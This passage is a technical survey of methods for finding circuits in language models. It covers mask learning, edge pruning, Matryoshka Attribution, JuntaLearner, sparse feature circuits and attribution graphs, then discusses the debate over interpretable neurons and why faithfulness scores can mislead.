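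CoAx also needs the right primary set as input. With other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in how much removing them changed the output, the score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40. Adding four irrelevant heads to the correct set lowered it to 0.74. Wang and colleagues had already identified the primary set for IOI, but on a new task researchers would have to find it themselves, and noising, the usual first step, ranks one of the three name movers 142nd out of 144 heads.

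## Learning which set of components to keep

Unlike CoAx, mask learning doesn't need a known set of components to start from. It searches for a whole set at once. Researchers give every node or edge a number α between 0 and 1, called its mask, and use it to mix the component's own activation *z* with the counterfactual one *z′*:

α · z + (1 − α) · z′

A circuit corresponds to masks that are all 0 or 1. Allowing values in between makes the output change smoothly with the masks, so researchers can train them by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Most methods minimise something like

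loss = D(full model, masked model) + λ × (sum of the masks)

where D is usually the KL divergence between the two outputs. The second term is a charge for each component kept, and λ sets the price. After training, researchers round the masks to 0 or 1.

Learning the masks together can keep components that separate scores miss, as an OR gate shows. In an invented example, components A and B have masks *a* and *b*, D is 4 × (1 − min(*a* + *b*, 1)), and λ is 1. When both masks are at 1, lowering either one slightly doesn't change D, so attribution patching misses both components. During training, the penalty pulls both masks down, but once *a* + *b* drops below 1, D rises faster than the penalty falls. Training therefore stops at *a* + *b* = 1 instead of discarding both components.

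Setting a = b = 0.5 gives the same loss as keeping A alone, but it isn't a circuit, and rounding it would keep both components or neither. Many methods avoid this by sampling the masks at random during training and learning the probability of keeping each component. If A and B are each kept independently half the time, both are missing in a quarter of the runs. The average loss is then 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2, compared with 1 for always keeping A and never keeping B.

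This loss still gives no reason to keep a backup. A alone is perfectly faithful, and adding B costs 1 and gains nothing.

### Edge pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a mask on every edge. They draw each mask from a "hard concrete" distribution, which comes from work on compressing neural networks. Let *u* be a random number between 0 and 1, *q* the number that training adjusts, and σ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Then

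s = σ(⅔ · log(u / (1 − u)) + q)

α = 1.2s − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

Because of the stretching and cutting off, α is often exactly 0 or 1. It is exactly 0 about 3% of the time at q = 0 and about 71% of the time at q = −3.

Instead of a fixed price per edge, edge pruning has a target. If *r* is the share of edges removed so far and *t* the target share, the penalty is

λ₁(t − r) + λ₂(t − r)²

Training adjusts the masks to lower the loss but adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the pressure on *r* keeps growing while *r* is below the target. The target rises from 0 during the run. Runs usually end with *r* slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set the target's final value above 1, which *r* cannot reach.

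Researchers compared three methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates in GPT-2 small, with 96.6% of edges removed. Unlike earlier researchers, they tested the methods on prompts they kept out of the search.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
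| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Only edge pruning did better than choosing at random between the two names, which would give about 0.69. Edge pruning's running time barely grows with more prompts because the number of training steps is fixed. The paper presents this as a speed advantage over EAP, but EAP's 21-second run is the fairer comparison because EAP gained nothing from the extra prompts. On simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template, the three methods were much closer.

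Edge pruning uses a lot of memory because each edge into a node has its own mask. Every node receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store each output separately instead of keeping one running sum in the residual stream. Each run on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges, took 32 H100 GPUs and about 35 hours. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% right, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. The two circuits share 653 edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested a role for only one pair of heads, so most of what the circuits do remained unexplained.

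When only edges had masks, training stalled with too many edges left in the circuit, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node that can switch off all its outgoing edges together. Across 12 random starts on each of three tasks, the circuits were about equally faithful, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50 to 70% of their combined edges.

They also removed single edges from the finished circuits and from the full model. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuits. Some edges that made no difference to the model made a small difference to the circuits, as expected if the circuits lack backups.

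### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson proposed a different way of drawing the masks, called uniform gradient sampling (UGS), in their paper on optimal ablation. Each edge has a number θ, the estimated probability that it belongs in the best circuit. With w = θ(1 − θ), training sets the edge's mask to

- a random value between 0 and 1, with probability w
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
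- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

An undecided edge, with θ = 0.5, gets an in-between mask 25% of the time, is fully on 37.5% of the time, and is fully off the other 37.5%. An edge with θ = 0.9 gets an in-between mask 9% of the time, is fully on 85.5% of the time, and is fully off 5.5%. The method therefore samples in-between masks more often for edges that are still in doubt.

To update θ, UGS averages the gradient of the loss with respect to an edge's mask over the prompts where that mask was between 0 and 1, then adds the gradient of the sparsity penalty. As in integrated gradients, this average captures the full difference between ablating the edge and keeping it. But UGS also turns the other edges on or off according to their own probabilities, so it measures the edge's effect inside circuits like the one training is approaching, not only in the intact model.

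On IOI with counterfactual ablation, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. ACDC needed about twice as many edges to match that divergence. UGS also beat EAP and an edge version of the hard concrete method at every circuit size, on both IOI and greater-than.

Mask learning can train the constants for optimal ablation at the same time as the masks. ACDC and EAP can't practically do this, because the best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit. The choice of ablation also changes how good the manual IOI circuit looks. Under three other types of ablation, learned circuits with fewer edges had about 85% less divergence than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less divergence. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing raises the manual circuit's measured divergence under the other ablations. That is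 plausible, but it assumes that the manual circuit contains the right components.

### What makes masks hard to train

The penalty λ or the target has to be tuned, because the right value varies. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), which learns masks for nodes of several sizes at once, chose its penalty for each task and model through trial runs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) had many settings that were hard to choose by hand, so it used a separate search program to retune them for each combination of model and task.

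Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, add two objections. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent may not find the best set. The number of masks also grows with the number of possible edges, so two layers with 10,000 nodes each would need 100 million masks. They propose linear regression on stored activations instead, but concede that masks have the advantage of optimising faithfulness directly.

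Training a small network to produce the masks from features of the model's weights avoids the need for a free parameter for every edge. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* does this by adapting PGExplainer, a tool for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) uses another variation, DiscoGP, which learns masks for both individual weights and edges. Its loss has a third term that penalizes the masks if the rest of the model, outside the circuit, can still perform the task well. At the OR gate, this term favors keeping B as well as A, because a circuit with only A leaves a working route outside it.

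### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, removed the sparsity term altogether. Their method, MAttr, appeared in September 2026 and is named after Russian nesting dolls. It learns one score per component, and the scores give an order in which to add components to the circuit. For *n* components, it works as follows:

1. Set every score to 0.
2. Draw a budget *k* at random, with every whole number from 1 to n − 1 equally likely.
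3. Draw a pair of prompts with their answers.
4. Find the constant *c* for which the sum of σ(score + c) over all components is exactly *k*. This takes a simple numerical search, since the sum always rises with *c*.
5. Set each component's mask to σ(score + c).
6. Run the model on the original prompt, mixing each component's current output with its counterfactual value according to its mask.
7. Compute a loss that is low if the model still prefers the original answer. For the main experiments, this means maximising the logit difference.
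8. Use the gradient of the loss to update the scores, then return to step 2. After the last step, output the scores.

Steps 4 and 5 are a soft version of "keep the top *k*". For four components with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the masks are:

| Component | Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| C | 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| D | −1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
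| Sum | | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The masks must sum to a fixed total, so one component's mask can increase only if another's decreases. This constraint replaces a sparsity penalty and leaves no penalty weight to tune. As the scores move further apart during training, the masks get closer to 0 and 1.

Changing the budget adds the same constant to every score, so the components stay in the same order and each mask rises as the budget grows. Researchers can get a circuit of any size by taking that many components from the top of the list. One training run therefore gives circuits of every size, each containing all the smaller ones. Older methods need a different penalty for keeping components, and a separate training run, for each size. Arora and colleagues report that covering the range of sizes this way takes about 50 times as much compute as MAttr.

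The best circuits of different sizes need not be nested, meaning that a larger one may not contain the smaller one. Suppose components A and B restore nothing separately but restore 4 points of logit difference together, while C restores 1 point by itself. Then C is the best single component, but it isn't in the best pair, which is A and B. MAttr has to compromise between these two circuits. This may not matter much in practice, because when Arora and colleagues trained two older mask methods separately at different sizes, the resulting circuits were almost nested.

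MAttr is closely related to the gradient methods. At the first step all scores are 0, so every mask equals k/n and every component is set partway between its values on the two prompts. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of ordinary gradient descent gives, on average, scores equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. MAttr differs in its later steps, when it tests each component with the high-scoring ones mostly intact and the low-scoring ones mostly replaced. The weaker gradient methods' results differed from MAttr's mainly for MLPs, and much less for attention heads.

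Scoring whole MLPs and heads required tuning only the learning rate, and a wide range of values worked. Finer components, such as single neurons, needed one more change to the optimiser. MAttr ranks first on the MIB benchmark leaderboard.

When budgets are drawn evenly, half of them keep more than half the model, and at those sizes nearly any ordering works. Arora and colleagues therefore also measured how often the right answer still scores higher than the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count for more. By this measure, MAttr was sometimes slightly behind integrated gradients. Drawing more small budgets put it ahead but made it somewhat worse on large circuits.

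### JuntaLearner

MAttr keeps the chosen components and replaces the rest. JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra* in October 2026, does the opposite. It noises the chosen set and looks for the sets that do the most damage. The candidates in their main experiments are attention heads, and each has an inclusion score that starts at 0. The method works as follows:

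1. Choose a decreasing series of set sizes. The default for GPT-2 small is 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
2. Add random noise to every inclusion score and take the *k* heads with the highest totals, where *k* is the current size. Repeat to get several sets.
3. For each set, optionally choose some heads downstream of it as witnesses, and pin them to their values on the original prompt.
4. Noise the whole set on several pairs of prompts and measure the drop in logit difference.
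5. Update the inclusion scores to make damaging sets more likely. Membership of a set is all or nothing and has no gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation of the choice.
6. Move to the next size when the top of the ranking stops changing or the steps for this size run out.
7. At the end, rank the heads by their gradients, added up over the whole run.

Large sets come first because some effects appear only when several heads are disabled together. If a name mover and its backups are in the same set, the backups can't take over. Smaller sets then help to separate the heads that matter from those that were only in the same set.

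The final ranking uses each head's summed gradients instead of its inclusion score. The optimiser rescales each head's updates, so a head with a large effect on a few steps can end up with the same score as one with a small effect on every step, while the gradients preserve the difference. Before summing the gradients, the method normalises each step and caps each head's contribution so that no single step dominates.

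Witnesses deal with backups that are outside the set. In the notation used earlier for noising, with *M* the set and *W* the witnesses, the score is

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

The witnesses keep their original values in both terms, so they can't change in response to the damage. In the example of the two rock throwers, this amounts to assuming that Billy's rock misses, as it did, so whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy. Since nobody knows beforehand which heads are backups, the method averages over random choices of witnesses.

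In the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using witnesses moves the name movers from below their backups to above them, which matches their roles in the intact model. The name movers rise from 0.14 to 1.16, and the backups fall from 0.74 to 0.60.

Pinning a backup component to its original value works if the backup is normally inactive. It doesn't help if two heads always supply the same signal, because pinning the second leaves that signal in place.

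### Kill and net

Faithfulness doesn't show whether the intact model needs the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also measure what happens when they noise the circuit and leave the rest of the model free to respond:

kill = (m(intact) − m(circuit noised)) / (m(intact) − m(all candidates noised))

Here *m* is the average logit difference. Suppose it is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.5 with every head noised and 1.2 with only the circuit noised. Then kill is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. This test uses no witnesses, so backups outside the circuit lower the score.

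A circuit can have a high kill score because it contains heads that the model needs for everything. To check for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noise the same heads while the model does other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

If the circuit above has kill scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 on four other tasks, the −0.2 counts as 0, so that helping one task can't make up for harming another. The average is then 0.6 / 4 = 0.15, and net is 0.65. Net is near 0 if the circuit is no more important to its own task than to the others, which is roughly what Li and Subramani found for circuits made of larger components.

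### How close exact patching comes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on 15 combinations of model and task, using three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and five tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and tracking which object is in which box). The table shows averages over circuit sizes, with values capped at 1 and small circuits weighted more heavily. "Signed" rankings put heads that work against the answer at the bottom, while "absolute" rankings ignore the direction of the effect.

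| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact noising, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Exact noising, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
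| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The scores in the top row are optimistic because they use the best of 24 to 76 settings for each model and task, chosen separately for each measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores about the same as plain exact patching, even though exact patching ignores interactions. Misplacing some redundant heads evidently lowers scores less, on average, than the errors on IOI would suggest. Accounting for signs, which requires no extra computation, raised the kill score of exact noising by 0.08, far more than the 0.01 gap between it and JuntaLearner.

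JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on large models. Exact patching needs more compute as the number of heads grows, while the compute JuntaLearner needs depends only on the number of training steps, sets and pairs. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

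MAttr and JuntaLearner each do best on the measure closest to their training. MAttr had the highest worst-case faithfulness of any method (0.42), and beat JuntaLearner's default setting on faithfulness in 8 of the 15 cases. JuntaLearner's default did better on kill in 12 cases and on net in 13. MAttr may therefore be the better choice for finding a small set that can carry out a task, and JuntaLearner for disabling a behaviour without much damage elsewhere.

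It is less clear which parts of JuntaLearner help. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their training runs to estimate the effect of each setting. Starting with large sets and shrinking them did better than using single heads throughout on all three measures in all three models, but each of the nine differences was smaller than one standard deviation of the estimate.

The evidence for witnesses is weaker, despite the IOI example. The default settings don't pin any. Pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it lowered kill and faithfulness but raised net, and on each of the five tasks, the settings with the highest net used witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they didn't test this.

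## Circuits made of learned features

Most of the methods so far build circuits from attention heads and MLPs. Even when these components are well chosen, the circuit can be hard to explain, because each component does many jobs. For example, heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small belong to both the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit. A researcher who learns that the MLP in layer 9 matters for a task still doesn't know what it contributes.

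Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to use as the smaller units of a circuit. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. This works if few of the concepts come up at the same time, and it means that each neuron takes part in many patterns. If this explanation is right, directions are the best units for a circuit, and researchers have to find them first.

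### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here *x* is the activation, each *v* is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current prompt. The term *b* is the same on every prompt, and *ε* is the error, the part of the activation that the features don't capture. Training penalises both the error and the total strength of the features, so nearly all the *f*s are 0 on any one prompt.

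Suppose the dictionary contains v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), *b* is 0, and the activation is (2.7, 0.9). With f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, the features add up to (2.6, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is strongest.

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder approximates one step of the computation by reading the input of an MLP and predicting its output. Researchers use the transcoder's features in place of the MLP's neurons, so they can work out how one feature affects a later one without tracing the effect through the MLP's nonlinear functions.

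### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits out of SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer, with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where the counterfactual for "The teacher" is "The teachers". The method works as follows:

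1. Run both prompts and split the activations into features and errors.
2. Estimate the effect of patching each feature and each error, using integrated gradients with ten steps between its values on the two prompts.
3. Keep the nodes whose effects are larger than a threshold, whatever their sign.
4. Estimate the effects of the edges between nodes in a similar way, and keep the large ones.
5. Set every node outside the circuit to its average value and compute faithfulness on new prompts.

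The errors account for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues keep them as nodes in the circuit, so the features and errors add up exactly to the original activation. The circuit therefore shows how much of the behaviour passes through parts nobody has interpreted.

Feature circuits recovered most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to recover half. But the feature circuits included error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damaged the circuits, while removing those for attention and MLPs did less harm. Ablation gives fairer evidence of the features' advantage. Ablating only a few features destroyed the model's performance even with every error node left in place, whereas the same damage required ablating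 hundreds of neurons.

Marks and colleagues studied how the model handles phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". They raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in the circuit. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. The circuit is easy to interpret, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

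Features also helped fix a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. After someone inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, accuracy rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54.0%. Retraining the edited classifier raised accuracy to 93.1%. A comparison method that removed neurons instead of features reached only 75.5%.

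### Attribution graphs

Marks and colleagues averaged over many prompts to describe a task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. The Anthropic team first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024.

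Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. Because 50% is too low for the replacement to stand in for the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the error back at every layer and position, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may respond differently to interventions.

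Freezing those quantities makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of *s*, and w(s → t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the attention heads. The incoming edges of *t* add up to its total input. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.4 contributes 0.8. "Say Austin" receives 2.3 in total and becomes active if this is above its threshold.

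Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. If feature X supplies half of the input to the output node, and feature Y supplies 40% of the input to X, then Y's influence through X is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

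### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

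The graph contains both routes. On the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together activate "say Austin" features. On the shorter route, "Dallas" features activate "say Austin" features directly.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the original model:

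| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studied a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. This swap is the best evidence that the model first identifies the state and then its capital, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento.

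These interventions are blunter than ordinary patching. To suppress a group of features, Lindsey and colleagues set their activations to a negative multiple of the normal values, although feature activations are never negative in normal operation. The method also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph predicts. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

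Results for addition were less consistent. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one set of features for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, but the model answered 91.

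In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another with the effects of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the models' responses diverged more with each layer, so the graphs are more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains.

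### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successful cases, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

The biggest gap in the graphs is that they show what information the attention heads moved, but not why the heads attended where they did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two uses of "Aunt", which is the main step in an induction circuit. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through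 Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

Error nodes sometimes hide the computation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, but a feature's inactivity can matter when another feature has suppressed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features.

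The features may be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features. Grouping features by hand gets around this, but it takes time and depends on the researcher's judgement.

Cross-layer transcoders can also oversimplify. In one example, ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version put them all in layer 1. The second graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model strengthens the signal layer by layer.

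Researchers outside Anthropic can test these methods on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making the graphs on open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Comparing the units

A feature can have a convincing label without being a good unit for intervention. MIB tests this separately, in its causal variable track. Researchers propose a variable that the model might compute, then look for the part of an activation that holds it. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. Patching only the "carry" signal from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the expected answer.

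Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to patch. DAS learns new directions for the variable. Three others learn a mask over existing units: the plain dimensions of the activation, its principal components (the directions in which it varies most) or SAE features. The last patches the whole activation. The table gives averages over layers for four of their tests:

| Unit | Position of the answer, colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Position of the answer, science questions, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Carrying a one, Llama-3.1 |
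|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Plain dimensions | 66 | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Principal components | 53 | 64 | 63 | 37 |
| SAE features | 58 | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 43 | 48 | 35 |

DAS does best in all four, and SAE features do worse than plain dimensions. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from examples of the variable, and it can find directions that the model doesn't normally use. The masks for plain dimensions and SAE features were also learned from such examples, so the comparison between those two is fairer. It is evidence against using SAEs to isolate a known variable, but it doesn't test whether they help researchers discover variables that nobody has thought of, which was their purpose in Marks and colleagues' work.

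No method located the carry variable well, and the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable. The addition graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku is some evidence for this, since it has features for particular pairs of final digits and for rough sizes, but Haiku is a different model.

Researchers use the word "neuron" in two ways, which causes confusion. Mueller and colleagues and Marks and colleagues use it for any single dimension of an activation, including in the residual stream, while many others reserve it for the hidden units inside an MLP. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with these hidden units, after setting weakly active units to 0, and the transcoders did better on all their measures.

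### The case for neurons

*Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced circuits, describes a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers took this neuron as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

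Cammarata believes that most apparent polysemanticity arises when a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B. About 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

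As thezvi points out, the 90% isn't comparable to the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons interpreted in Cammarata's earlier work at OpenAI, although press coverage contrasted the two figures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison from GPT-2 XL itself, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Some of the increase comes from better tools, but some may come from a looser idea of what counts as one meaning.

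In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the hidden MLP units of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also grouped each neuron's strong activations by how the neuron interacts with the rest of the model. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

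AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

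Reactions to the essay varied. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks the essay uses too loose a definition of a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts describing neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron might do something dangerous in combination with another. thezvi considers the work important but overhyped.

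Nanda's point about combinations matters most for circuit discovery, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't reveal which neurons work together on a task. The interactions that make heads hard to score can also occur between neurons. Unlike features, though, neurons need no separate training and leave no reconstruction error. *Circuit Tracing* notes that researchers can build attribution graphs from neurons with the same steps used for features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argued in January 2026 that circuits made of neurons can be small.

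### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most weights forced to be exactly 0, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models with similar loss. The researchers checked that a circuit could do its task with the rest of the model ablated, and that the model failed at the task without it.

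Even single weights can be meaningful in such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested this on a sparse model trained on code and on a matched pair of models, one sparse and one dense, trained on simple stories. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models had an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in dense models, including Pythia-70M.

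Sparse weights make a model less capable for its size, so a small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that a commercial model does the task in the same way. The 2025 study therefore also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. Researchers can then change an interpretable part of the sparse model, carry the change over to the dense model, and check whether the dense model's behaviour changes as expected.

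## When a high faithfulness score misleads

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers run the test as well as on the circuit itself, whether it consists of heads, neurons or features. A worse circuit can also score higher than a better one.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared how seven earlier studies used ablation and found that no two made the same set of choices. Each study had to choose the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to noise or denoise, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

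These choices greatly affect the IOI circuit's score. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. They described it as a graph with particular edges but tested it by ablating heads. That leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including those that aren't in the graph, such as the ones from the previous-token heads straight to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the connections that aren't in the graph, the average recovery rose to nearly 150%, according to their blog post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The circuit that Wang and colleagues drew is therefore much less faithful than the one they tested.

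Smaller changes also moved the IOI score:

- Resampling, which inserts values from a single other prompt, gave lower scores than inserting averages over many prompts.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the circuit specifies.
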